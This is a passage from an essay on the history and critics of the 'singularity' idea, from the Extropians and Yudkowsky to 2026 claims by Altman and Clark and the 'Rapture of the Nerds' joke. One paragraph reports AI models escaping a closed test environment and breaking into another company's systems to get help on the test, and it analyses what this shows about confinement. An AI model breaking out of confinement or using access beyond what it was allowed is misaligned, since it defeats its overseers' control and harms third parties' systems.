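Between Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's bestseller, people discussed the idea mainly on the internet. The Extropians ran a mailing list from 1991 that covered life extension and freezing the dead, and Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued there about superintelligence. One Extropian, who wrote under the name Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity.

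The word "Singularitarian" later came to mean an activist. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that was possible and would benefit the world, and Singularitarians as people who worked to bring it about. Kurzweil used the word more broadly, for anyone who understood the singularity and had reflected on what it meant for their own life, which could include a well-informed opponent.

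Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. Within eight months he had begun to doubt this, and he turned to the question of how to make an AI friendly to people. The institute's main subject became the condition Good had attached to the last invention, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

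From 2006 to 2012 the institute held an annual Singularity Summit. The first, at Stanford University, included both Kurzweil and sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The summits also introduced believers to investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit, and through it they met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers.

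Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced in 2009, had a different purpose. It offered a ten-week summer programme, and shorter courses for executives, on how to use "exponential technologies" to solve large problems. It opened at NASA's Ames Research Center in California and was never an accredited university. Its courses sold businesses the idea of accelerating change without relying much on the prospect of superhuman machines. The institute, which represented the people most worried about an intelligence explosion, sold the summit and the name "Singularity" to the university at the end of 2012 and soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

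### "We're now, like, in the singularity"

Heads of AI companies took up the idea again in 2025. On 23 February, Elon Musk said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". In June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. Klainerman quotes him as writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

For Yudkowsky's "Event Horizon" school, the horizon is a limit on what people can predict. Klainerman, who researches black holes, takes Altman and Musk to mean a point of no return. That reading suits Altman's title, "The Gentle Singularity", because according to general relativity, a traveller who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing unusual on crossing the horizon, even though they can no longer turn back. The idea of a limit on prediction suits Altman badly, because he is confident about what comes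 next.

Altman went further in July 2026, saying on the podcast *Relentless* that "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). He recalled discussing this moment with colleagues at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and he expected it to be "hugely positive" for the world. The Turkish journalist Sabri Küstür reports that Altman described a quiet change rather than the sudden break of science fiction (*Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, 2026). Altman spoke of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point.

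Journalists disagreed about what Altman had announced. ABC News explained the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, which is close to Good's claim. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defined it as progress too fast for people to predict or control reliably, which is closer to Vinge's. It also warned that Altman had not claimed to have a system that could improve itself endlessly. The French site Gameblog's *« J'ai attendu ça toute ma vie »* said that machines had overtaken human intelligence. Altman's own words best fit Kurzweil's claim of accelerating change, because they describe a smooth curve without a tipping point. But he also accepts the core of Good's intelligence explosion, since he expects AI to take over more and more research and coding.

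Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find material that would help them with the test. This looks like a small version of the failure Vinge predicted, except that the models got out through a technical weakness, not by persuading anyone to release them. The incident shows that confinement can fail well before machines are superhuman, but because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, it is not evidence that careful confinement must fail.

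Other statements were too brief to interpret confidently. Hassabis told a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests there is a long way to go but does not define the end point. Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, dated the start of the singularity to 1 January 2026. Gameblog reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as essentially made up.

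In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at Oxford about the success of AI. He published it in his newsletter with a short story he had written about a positive singularity (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). That month he also put the chance that an AI system would train a more powerful successor without any human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

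On 17 October Clark told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* describes the feedback loop he had in mind. Better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these make better AI possible. This is the core claim of the intelligence explosion, but with people still involved, since Clark expects each scientist to supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts. In May he had said that AI that builds its own successor without human help, which is much closer to what Good described, was still in the future. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which carried a Reuters story, instead explained the singularity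 as AI development outpacing human control.

Clark's company, like Altman's, benefits if investors and governments believe that AI is about to transform the world. Clark (2026) partly acknowledges this in *Import AI 477*, where he describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people responsible for it. His argument can still be judged separately from his interests, and the economic figures in the lecture are more modest than the word "singularity" suggests. In an extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists modelled, American output grows from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 per cent a year. That would be astonishing for a rich country, but China's economy grew about as fast for three decades.

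## Where "the Rapture of the Nerds" came from and what it mocks

The nickname compares the singularity to the rapture, an event that many evangelical Christians, especially in the United States, expect before the end of the world. Its main biblical source is Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, written around AD 50 to a congregation worried about members who had died before Christ's return. Paul told them that dead believers would rise first, and the living would then be "caught up together with them in the clouds" to meet Christ in the air. The word "rapture" comes from the Latin verb that translators used for "caught up".

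For most of Christian history, readers took this passage to describe the same day as the resurrection and the Last Judgement. In the 1830s John Nelson Darby, an Anglo-Irish preacher in the Plymouth Brethren movement, divided Christ's return into two stages. Christ would first take all true believers, living and dead, to heaven. After a period of war and persecution called the tribulation, usually put at seven years, he would return openly to rule the earth for a thousand years.

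Everyone else stays behind, including churchgoers whose faith was not sincere. Those left behind can still convert, but they have to live through the tribulation. Believers can't bring about the Rapture or know its date, so they can only be ready for it. The Catholic and Orthodox churches and many Protestant ones do not teach a separate Rapture.

By the late 1990s the Rapture was familiar in American popular culture. The *Left Behind* novels, about people who miss it, began appearing in 1995 and sold tens of millions of copies. In *On our way to the technorapture*, a book review for the technology magazine *Red Herring*, Williams (1999) describes framed prints, laminated place mats and a bumper sticker that reads "In the event of the Rapture, this car will be driverless". He also cites a 1980s poll in which 39 per cent of Americans agreed that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture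 would come after it.

### The joke in *The Cassini Division*

Ken MacLeod, the Scottish novelist who made the comparison famous, had been a computer programmer and a Trotskyist activist. His novel *The Cassini Division* is the third in a series of four. Its narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, belongs to a force that guards a socialist Earth against the superhuman minds living on Jupiter.

In *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson summarised the novel's plot for his fellow Extropians. Long before the main events, a faction of space settlers called "outwarders" seized resources, killed many of the other settlers and uploaded more as slaves. They took apart one of Jupiter's moons, built a wormhole and turned themselves into huge creatures, each equivalent to a million human minds. Then they lost themselves in virtual reality and sent out viruses that destroyed every computer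 on Earth.

Ellen's line about "the Rapture for nerds" is a jibe at the outwarders. Like most people in her society, she thinks uploads are just machines with no inner life worth considering. Later she spends some time as an upload herself and realises that she was wrong. The outwarders in the book do get their Rapture, and they are conscious. Sullivan (2005) pointed out in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to a science-fiction discussion group, that people who quote the line tend to forget that Ellen changed her mind.

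Earth makes contact with the newer minds on Jupiter, which seem reasonable. But viruses from the planet then take over some visiting ships, and Ellen's side responds by destroying every mind there. Since uploads are people and not just machines, she may have committed genocide. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who quoted the phrase in the title of his review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999), could not decide whether she was humanity's saviour, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

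In the novel, the believers get their technology, and the book condemns what they do with it. Hanson told the Extropians that "people like us are clearly the bad guys", and he thought MacLeod saw selfishness as their great crime. The novel is not evidence of whether a real upload would be conscious, because a novelist can simply decide that uploads are. But it is poor support for anyone who quotes its joke to show that the singularity is impossible.

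In later comments, MacLeod did not treat the subject as absurd either. He told The Herald that someone would have to build motives into an artificial intelligence, or it would somehow generate its own, which might have nothing to do with anything people find attractive. This is close to the worry behind Good's condition that the machine be docile. In the book, Ellen's society lives by a creed called the true knowledge. Shalizi describes it as might-makes-right nihilism and later traced its long intellectual ancestry. In a reply published by Crooked Timber (2015), MacLeod admitted that his own route to the creed owed little to the thinkers Shalizi had found.

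### Who said it first?

Many writers credit MacLeod with inventing the phrase, but he apparently denies it. Charles Stross, a British novelist who knows him, wrote that MacLeod said he had "acquired" it elsewhere. Stross's comment appears in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a discussion with readers on the WELL, an online community. Stross could not remember the original source but promised to ask MacLeod again. This account is second-hand but somewhat credible, because authors seldom disown their best-known lines.

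The Extropians are an obvious possible source. Williams reported in June 1999 that they jokingly called the coming transformation "the technorapture". His article appeared a year after the novel, so it doesn't prove that their joke came first, and "technorapture" is a different phrase. But there is slight evidence that they did not get the idea from MacLeod. When Hanson searched the list's archives in October 2000, he found no mention of *The Cassini Division*, though he thought he remembered some discussion of it.

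The archives can't settle the matter because they are incomplete, and an Extropian could have made the joke in 1993 without leaving a public trace. In *Re: Nextropians* (1999), Yudkowsky learned from another member, Harvey Newstrom, that the list had once been open only to paying subscribers, who were not allowed to copy its messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early messages. Yudkowsky was horrified at the loss of what he took to be five years of messages.

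The comparison is older than the phrase. Vinge made it in 1986, in the afterword to *Marooned in Realtime*, calling it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in transcendental events, raised by the approaching millennium, should coincide with objective evidence for a singularity. The Australian writer Damien Broderick later claimed that he too had answered the joke before it was made, in a book he wrote in 1996. But the passage he quoted comes from a revised edition of 2001 and refers to the world's failure to end on 1 January 2000, so at least some of its wording is later than MacLeod's novel.

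The phrase was therefore in print by 1998, in the novel that most later writers cite as its source. Nobody has established who said it first.

### From "for nerds" to "of the nerds"

Shalizi used the original wording in 1999, and so did Sullivan in 2005. Sullivan noticed a "Singularity backlash" among science-fiction readers and asked them which singularity they were tired of. He used "Technorapture" for the most extreme version, in which intelligence or technology grows exponentially over a few hours and everyone on Earth is uploaded and perhaps vanishes from the physical universe. He thought it reasonable to reject that version. But he warned that readers who wanted fiction without any enhanced intelligence would have trouble calling it scientific, because he expected genetic selection to raise human intelligence even if AI never worked.

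By about February 2006 the wording had begun to change from "the Rapture for nerds" to "the Rapture of the Nerds". A reader on Benjamin Rosenbaum's blog (2006) asked whether, if the singularity was "the Rapture of the Nerds", nerd hell was other people. The new form may have caught on because it sounds like *Revenge of the Nerds*, a popular 1984 film comedy. "The Rapture for nerds" suggests a substitute for people who don't believe in the real one, and the new wording shifts the emphasis slightly to who gets to go.

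The Canadian novelist Cory Doctorow used the second form, and credited it to MacLeod, in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007), a column for the science-fiction magazine *Locus*. He contrasted two views of history: the world declines from a lost paradise until it can get no worse and ends, or each generation improves on the last until people can imagine no more improvements. Doctorow called the singularity the end point of the second view, a "progressive apocalypse" that mirrors the religious one. But he defined Vinge's singularity as the moment when people can upload their minds, copy them and run them faster. That description fits Kurzweil's hopes better, since Vinge's definition requires only an intelligence greater than ours and none of his four routes depends on uploading.

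Canavan (2008) quotes Stross's complaint that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and treated the singularity as "magic pixie dust" with unlimited powers. Stross also credited MacLeod with naming it the rapture of the nerds, but four years later he reported that MacLeod had found the phrase elsewhere.

By then the joke had spread beyond science fiction. Richard Dooling's *Rapture for the Geeks*, a non-fiction book about machines overtaking people, came out in 2008. A New Zealand broadcaster then gave a radio talk mainly about the phrase, and it.gen.nz's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2009) contains his notes. He suspected that MacLeod had wanted to mock the "breathless enthusiasm" for moving into a machine, and he found the idea of the singularity rather smug. But he concluded that it gave at least as much reason for concern as for adoration.

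People disagreed about how hostile the phrase was. In *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, one participant wrote that the phrase had "denigrated" the singularity, with some cause. Another replied that MacLeod had coined it, so it was ironic but "not straightforwardly negative". The second reading fits the novel, but the reason given for it fails if MacLeod did not coin the phrase.

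### Doctorow and Stross's novel

Doctorow and Stross used the phrase as the title of a 2012 comic novel, which they built from two earlier novellas and a new third part. It is set late in the twenty-first century and follows Huw, a man who hates technology and serves on a jury that decides which new inventions to release to the public. In the WELL discussion, Doctorow described their attitude to the singularity as "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", though the title suggests an attack on it. Parts of the idea excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters.

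In the same discussion, Doctorow said that the singularity was best understood as a metaphor for present anxiety about the speed of technological change and was not useful as a literal prediction. He added that it shows what happens to the old belief that mind and body are separate when that belief comes under enormous secular and technological pressure. That description fits uploading, which assumes that a mind can leave its body. Good's argument doesn't need that assumption, because it concerns a machine that never had a human body.

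Stross saw the book as part of a second wave of criticism. He thought that a new idea in science fiction usually provoked a backlash within about a decade and a more careful response after that. He wrote that it would be "kind of cool" if everyone went "uploading up to AI heaven" tomorrow, and he called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". But as a writer he had become more comfortable with futures without a singularity. He estimated that about 80 per cent of the world of 2022 already existed in 2012, that another 18 per cent was in laboratories or in companies' plans, and that only the last 2 per cent was very hard to predict.

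### Five things the joke can mean

People who call the singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds" may be accusing its believers of wanting to escape the world, waiting for a higher power to rescue them, predicting when it will come, or thinking themselves a chosen few. Or they may mean that it will not happen. Someone can accept one of these charges without accepting the others.

The charge of escapism fits the outwarders, who end up lost in virtual reality, and anyone who hopes to upload their mind to avoid death. The charge concerns motives, and a strong wish for something is a good reason to distrust a person's unsupported claim that it is coming. But Good published his premises, so readers can check them without knowing what he hoped for.

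Good is more exposed to the charge of waiting for rescue. His hope that the machine would save humanity and explain how to control it does look like faith in a higher power, though one that people would have to build first. But an intelligence explosion could happen without rescuing anyone. Stross's remark about pixie dust is a more fundamental objection. A writer who assumes that a superhuman mind can do anything has already assumed that it can improve itself without limit. Good has to show that greater intelligence would be enough to overcome the particular obstacles to building a better machine.

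The Rapture is an odd comparison for mocking people who set dates, because Christians who believe in it usually hold that no one can know the day. Preachers who name one, as the American broadcaster Harold Camping did for 21 May 2011, break with that doctrine. Still, the charge fits some singularity forecasts. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, remarked that people who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die, according to a newspaper article that a reader quoted on the WELL. Kurzweil will be ninety-seven in 2045 if he lives that long, which may be one reason he takes supplements. Good chose 1978, when he would be sixty-one, and later the end of the century, and he was wrong both times. Those failures count against his estimates of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against his claim about what would follow, which contains no date.

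The idea of an elect has the least to do with Good. In Darby's doctrine God takes the faithful, and in the version the joke mocks, the technically gifted go first or go alone. In Good's argument nobody is taken up, and the machine leaves everyone behind, including the engineers who built it. Who would benefit is still a serious question. Steven Francis Murphy, one of Doctorow's readers, objected that stories about the singularity tend to assume that everyone will want uploading and be able to afford it. Hanson doubted that "selfish techie nerds" would have much say in the matter, arguing that broad social forces bring about most change and that coalitions of many kinds of people control any organisation large enough to have real power.

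Only the last meaning, that the singularity will not happen, contradicts Good, and the joke gives no reason to believe it. The joke relies on listeners already thinking that the Rapture is false and assuming that anything similar must be false too. An evangelical who expects the Rapture could hear the comparison without concluding that the singularity won't happen. Stross, at least, offered arguments as well as mockery in *Three arguments against the singularity*, which the website CodeProject reposted. He complained there that readers of his novel *Accelerando* took him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot", and he summed up his real opinion as "Santa Claus doesn't exist" before setting out the arguments.

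## Does the comparison with religion hold?

Scholars of religion who study the singularity usually compare it with millenarianism, the expectation that the world will be totally transformed, usually soon and for the better. Belief in the Rapture is one kind of millenarianism. Most of these scholars study where the expectation comes from and what it does for the people who hold it, rather than whether machines will transform the world.

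### Ancient hopes in popular science

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the hope back to the Middle Ages. Theologians taught that humanity had lost its original perfection when Adam fell, and some came to believe that the practical crafts could help people recover it. Noble followed this belief from the monasteries to the twentieth-century engineers who worked on nuclear weapons, space travel and AI. His medieval figures included Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who expected a new age of the Spirit.

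Robert Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, also traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology. This history shows that people hoped to perfect themselves through technology long before they had computers. It is less useful for explaining why any particular engineer expects intelligent machines, since someone who has never heard of Joachim may expect them after watching a program play chess.

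Geraci's best-known work compares religious texts with popular books about robots and AI. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in the popular books. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) named the most important of these books, two by Kurzweil and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

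In ancient works such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, evil powers make good people suffer, but God is about to defeat them and establish a pure kingdom. Because sin has tainted human beings, they need glorified, angelic bodies to live there. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the problem is the biological body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. Evolution guarantees victory over these limits, as God guarantees victory over evil in the older works. The new world is cyberspace, where uploaded minds live for ever as software. With enough computing power, they could simulate the dead so exactly that the copies would count as resurrected.

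These parallels are specific, and Kurzweil invites some of them. Geraci notes that Kurzweil has called this work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion.

Geraci also uses Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, the indigenous Japanese religion, natural and manufactured objects have sacred power, as people do. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. None of these beliefs requires leaving the body or waiting for the end of an age, so building robots does not by itself lead people to prophesy. Two countries are a small sample, though, and a prediction that is popular mainly in one culture may still be correct.

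In AI and Faith's interview *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, Geraci admitted that a scholar who looks for parallels can usually find some. He compared himself to the proverbial worker with a hammer, although he didn't think he was far wrong. At its simplest, he said, the comparison is that both perspectives put their faith in an imminent transition to a perfect new world that resolves the problems of this one. That description would also fit a good deal of revolutionary politics. His case therefore depends on more detailed likenesses, such as new bodies and the resurrection of the dead, neither of which appears in Good's argument.

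### Living among the believers

In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), the anthropologist Beth Singler draws on her fieldwork, online and in person, among groups interested in superintelligence and among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. She found optimism at a transhumanist event, but also despair about the future in these groups' discussions. This despair fits badly with the idea that believers simply expect to be saved.

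*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) suggests that AI can be seen as a millenarian project because its ultimate goal, a machine with general intelligence equal to ours, always seems to lie in the future. But a religious group whose predicted day passes has no results to show, whereas AI researchers have produced programs that play chess at champion level, translate and converse fluently. The goal also no longer always lies ahead, because Altman and Clark announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Someone could defend the comparison by pointing out that some Christian theologians hold that the kingdom of God has already arrived, but the comparison would then fit whatever AI companies said.

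The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked in *Software Immortals* (2012) whether the hope of living on as software is science or faith. She began with the biologist Julian Huxley, who called human life "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance" and thought science could remove most of its limitations. The hope depends on Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. No experiment on an uploaded mind could confirm this view, because a mere copy would also insist that it had survived. Anyone who uploaded their mind to escape death would therefore be relying on a claim they could not test, which can fairly be called faith. People could test Good's claim, however, by checking whether a machine had designed a better machine.

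Whether any of this amounts to a religion depends on the definition. According to The Guardian's *God in the Machine*, most transhumanists are atheists, and many see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. They have no religion if religion requires a god. In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, the intellectual historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson places transhumanism between religion and secularism.

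In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) go further and argue that transhumanism can count as a religion. They use the psychologist William James's 1902 definition of religion as what individuals feel, do and experience in relation to whatever they consider divine. James valued such experiences for their effects on a person's life, regardless of their cause, and his examples included insights he had after inhaling nitrous oxide. His approach helps explain why transhumanism matters to people, but it cannot be used to test forecasts.

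### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil compared

The comparison works much better for some versions of the singularity than for others.

| | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imminent break in history** | Likely by 2000, unless machine intelligence has a ceiling | Likely by 2030, unless the hardware falls short | Expected in 2045, on a smooth curve |
| **Transcendent agent** | A machine that people build | Minds beyond human understanding | People who have merged with machines |
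| **Salvation** | Possible, but so is extermination | Possible, but so is extinction | Expected |
| **Immortality** | Perhaps for the human race | For individuals, in the best outcome | For individuals, through medicine and uploading |
| **An elect** | Nobody | An enhanced elite, which he feared | Those who live long enough and accept the technology |
| **Dates** | 1978, then before 2000 | 2005 to 2030 | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the singularity |
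| **Response to failed dates** | Kept the argument but lost hope | Not yet needed | New promises with later dates |

All three men expected the break within a few decades, as apocalyptic writers usually do. But in the ancient texts the end is certain because God has decided on it. Kurzweil comes close to this certainty, since he believes a law of progress makes the outcome practically inevitable. Good, however, gave odds and accepted that there might be no explosion. Vinge described in advance how the world would look if he was wrong, which a prophet who speaks for God has no reason to do.

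The agent that brings about the change is a weaker match. God needs no help to bring about the last day, but people have to build, fund and power Good's machine. Vinge's minds are, like God, beyond human understanding, and he did write about "benevolent gods". In Kurzweil's version, people become the higher power themselves. He has even suggested that superintelligent humans might engineer new universes, a power that believers usually attribute only to God.

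The comparison with Good fails most clearly on salvation. The Rapture saves the faithful by definition, but Good's argument would still be right if an intelligence explosion took place and the machines then exterminated humanity.

Someone who accepts the comparison can answer that religious apocalypses are violent too. A February 2026 essay from the Social Science Research Council argues that in stories about AI, as in many Jewish and Christian ones, upheaval has to come before paradise. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former evangelical and former transhumanist, sees echoes of the final judgement in visions of an AI catastrophe, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

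But the upheaval in Revelation punishes the wicked and leads to a new heaven and a new earth. In the outcome Good feared, the machines would kill everyone, including the people who had warned against them, and might leave a world with no conscious beings. If predicting either paradise or extinction is a sign of religion, then warnings about nuclear war are religious too.

Kurzweil comes closest to Christianity in predicting personal immortality. His prediction also implies something like an elect, the people chosen for salvation, although he does not want to exclude anyone. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, quotes a talk that Kurzweil gave in 2024 about "longevity escape velocity". He said that by 2029 medical progress would give people back a full year of life for every year that passed, "if you're diligent". The people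 saved would be those who look after themselves until then. Vinge also expected the technology to favour some people over others, but he regarded this as a danger.

Religious groups have found many ways to survive a failed prophecy. The English prophet Joanna Southcott died in 1814 claiming to be pregnant with a child conceived by divine power. An autopsy found no pregnancy. A century later, members of a new religious society in Bedford decided that their leader, a widow called Mabel Barltrop, was that child.

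Kurzweil tends to postpone his promises about long life. Becker's strongest point against him in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) is that Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024. It could not, and in 2024 he made a new promise for 2029. Engineers also miss deadlines and set new ones, so a second date alone is not a sign of faith. A better test is whether the forecaster changes his method after a miss, and Kurzweil still relies on accelerating progress.

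Good's response was almost the opposite. He also moved his dates, but by 1998 he had dropped the comforting part of his prediction, replacing "survival" with "extinction", and he still expected the explosion. Someone who believed in the explosion for comfort would then have had no reason to keep believing in it.

### Ideology and power

Other critics worry more about what belief in the singularity does to people who do not share it than about whether it is a religion. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made this complaint from inside the industry. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers think that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, and that people are nothing more than such patterns. They dismiss subjective experience, explain all creativity by something like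 Darwinian evolution, and expect software to improve as quickly as hardware. The sixth and most dramatic belief is that computers will soon become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020, making it impossible to be human or changing greatly what being human is like.

Lanier thought these beliefs were already doing harm. He argued that people who expect machines to become intelligent put up with bad software and even adapt to it, making themselves stupid in ways that make the software seem clever. Americans, for example, borrowed money they did not need because the programs that calculated credit ratings rewarded it. He also feared that programmers would build their philosophy into the software that runs society, where others could hardly escape it. In his view, the belief in a coming cataclysm shared a doctrine of historical predestination with some of the worst ideologies in history.

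His example of the credit ratings still holds, because it does not depend on how good the machines become. His claim that AI is better understood as a belief system than as a technology is less convincing now, since many people use AI every day without believing anything about the future.

The six beliefs also don't form a single creed. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that subjective experience matters. Good thought so too, as his remarks about a "zombie world" show. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the belief that people are only patterns.

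Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a broader critique in 2023, when they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism aims to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives priority to the long-term future. In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argued that these ideas drive much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. They traced the values behind that effort to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also argued that the effort harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, and that its leaders talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

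Gebru and Torres's strongest point is that researchers should work on defined tasks, because people can then develop safety procedures for them. This point depends on neither eugenics nor religion. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but no list of tests can cover a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is also a problem for Good, who wanted an ultraintelligent machine to solve whatever problems people had and assumed that people would know whether it was docile.

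The promise of utopia can also make any cost seem acceptable. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page where Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper, mocks the "measly price" of seven trillion dollars that it attributes to Altman. If the possible benefit has no limit, even a small chance of it seems to justify almost any sum. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite, uses the same reasoning. This reasoning is hard to trust because it supports any project equally well, as long as the promoters promise enough.

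The argument from eugenics is weaker. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist, but his opinions do not show what someone who uses the word today believes. Critics would have to show that the old attitudes still influence what companies build. Ali (2019) connects AI and apocalyptic thought through race and domination, using the term "algorithmic racism", and complains that Geraci's work omits the history of colonialism. If he is right, a study that treats the singularity only as a set of beliefs will leave out the people it harms.

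Other critics think TESCREAL lumps too much together. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the idea was highly polemical and ignored many other strands in the history of AI. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objected there to being grouped with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to develop quickly. According to Brennan, Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, while many advocates of AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that readers learn anything from the label. At the least, they can't infer from it what any one person thinks, since someone can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without wanting to live for ever.

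Torres replies that the disagreements are like quarrels within a family, and Brennan partly agrees, saying that "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran". People in these quarrels now use the comparison with religion to attack their opponents. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", by which he meant people who warn that AI could end humanity, though those people overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Torres considers Andreessen's own camp part of the same religion, so each side can call the other's predictions a matter of faith without examining them.

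### What a religious resemblance can prove

The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He treated the two as alternatives, but an idea can resemble a religious one and still be true. Rejecting it because of its origin or appeal is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

In cosmology, for example, Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". Fred Hoyle, who later gave the theory the mocking name "Big Bang", disliked it partly because it reminded him of religious creation. The resemblance was real, but evidence settled the question, especially the faint radiation that astronomers discovered in 1964, which the theory explained much better than Hoyle's rival theory did.

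Defenders of Good can add that critics can attack his premises without comparing them to religion, and some do. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) quotes Good's sentence about the explosion and then argues that slow experiments would hold back even a superintelligent machine.

Geraci mostly avoids the genetic fallacy because he says that the promises of apocalyptic AI matter socially whether or not they are plausible. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he remarks that prophetic books have a poor record of producing apocalypses, but his main objection is that the step from a program that answers emails to a godlike machine is larger than proponents admit. That objection disputes one of the argument's premises, and people could agree with it whatever their religious beliefs.

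The critics have a better argument than guilt by association, which is that people tend to believe what they want to believe and to fit new facts into stories they already know. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, applies this to predictions of disaster as well as to hopes. It suggests that implicit religious narratives may distort people's judgement of AI, and that the philosopher Toby Ord therefore overestimates its dangers compared with those of climate change. The essay examines apocalyptic claims by evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. Climate science shows that a frightening forecast can have strong evidence behind it, so apocalyptic claims have to be judged on their evidence.

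The decibans that Turing and Good used to score evidence at Bletchley Park can measure how much an expert's motives weaken a prediction. An impartial expert might have a 60 per cent chance of predicting an intelligence explosion if one were coming and a 10 per cent chance if it were not. The prediction would then multiply the odds of an explosion by six, which is a score of 7.8 decibans. An expert who longs for the explosion might have an 80 per cent chance of predicting it if it were coming and a 70 per cent chance if it were not, so that prediction would score only 0.6 decibans. A hundred experts with the same longing would not add much more evidence, because their opinions would not be independent.

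When people long for the singularity, their prediction that it will come is almost worthless as evidence. Their longing is a reason to ignore their confidence and examine the argument, but it is no reason to think they are wrong.

Critics can make a stronger case from the historical record. Almost everyone who has announced an imminent transformation of the world has been wrong, so the next person to do so should expect scepticism. But the starting odds depend on what the singularity is compared with. Farming and industry did transform human life, so someone who counts the singularity among new technologies will start with higher odds than someone who counts it among prophecies. The record also cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to count it.

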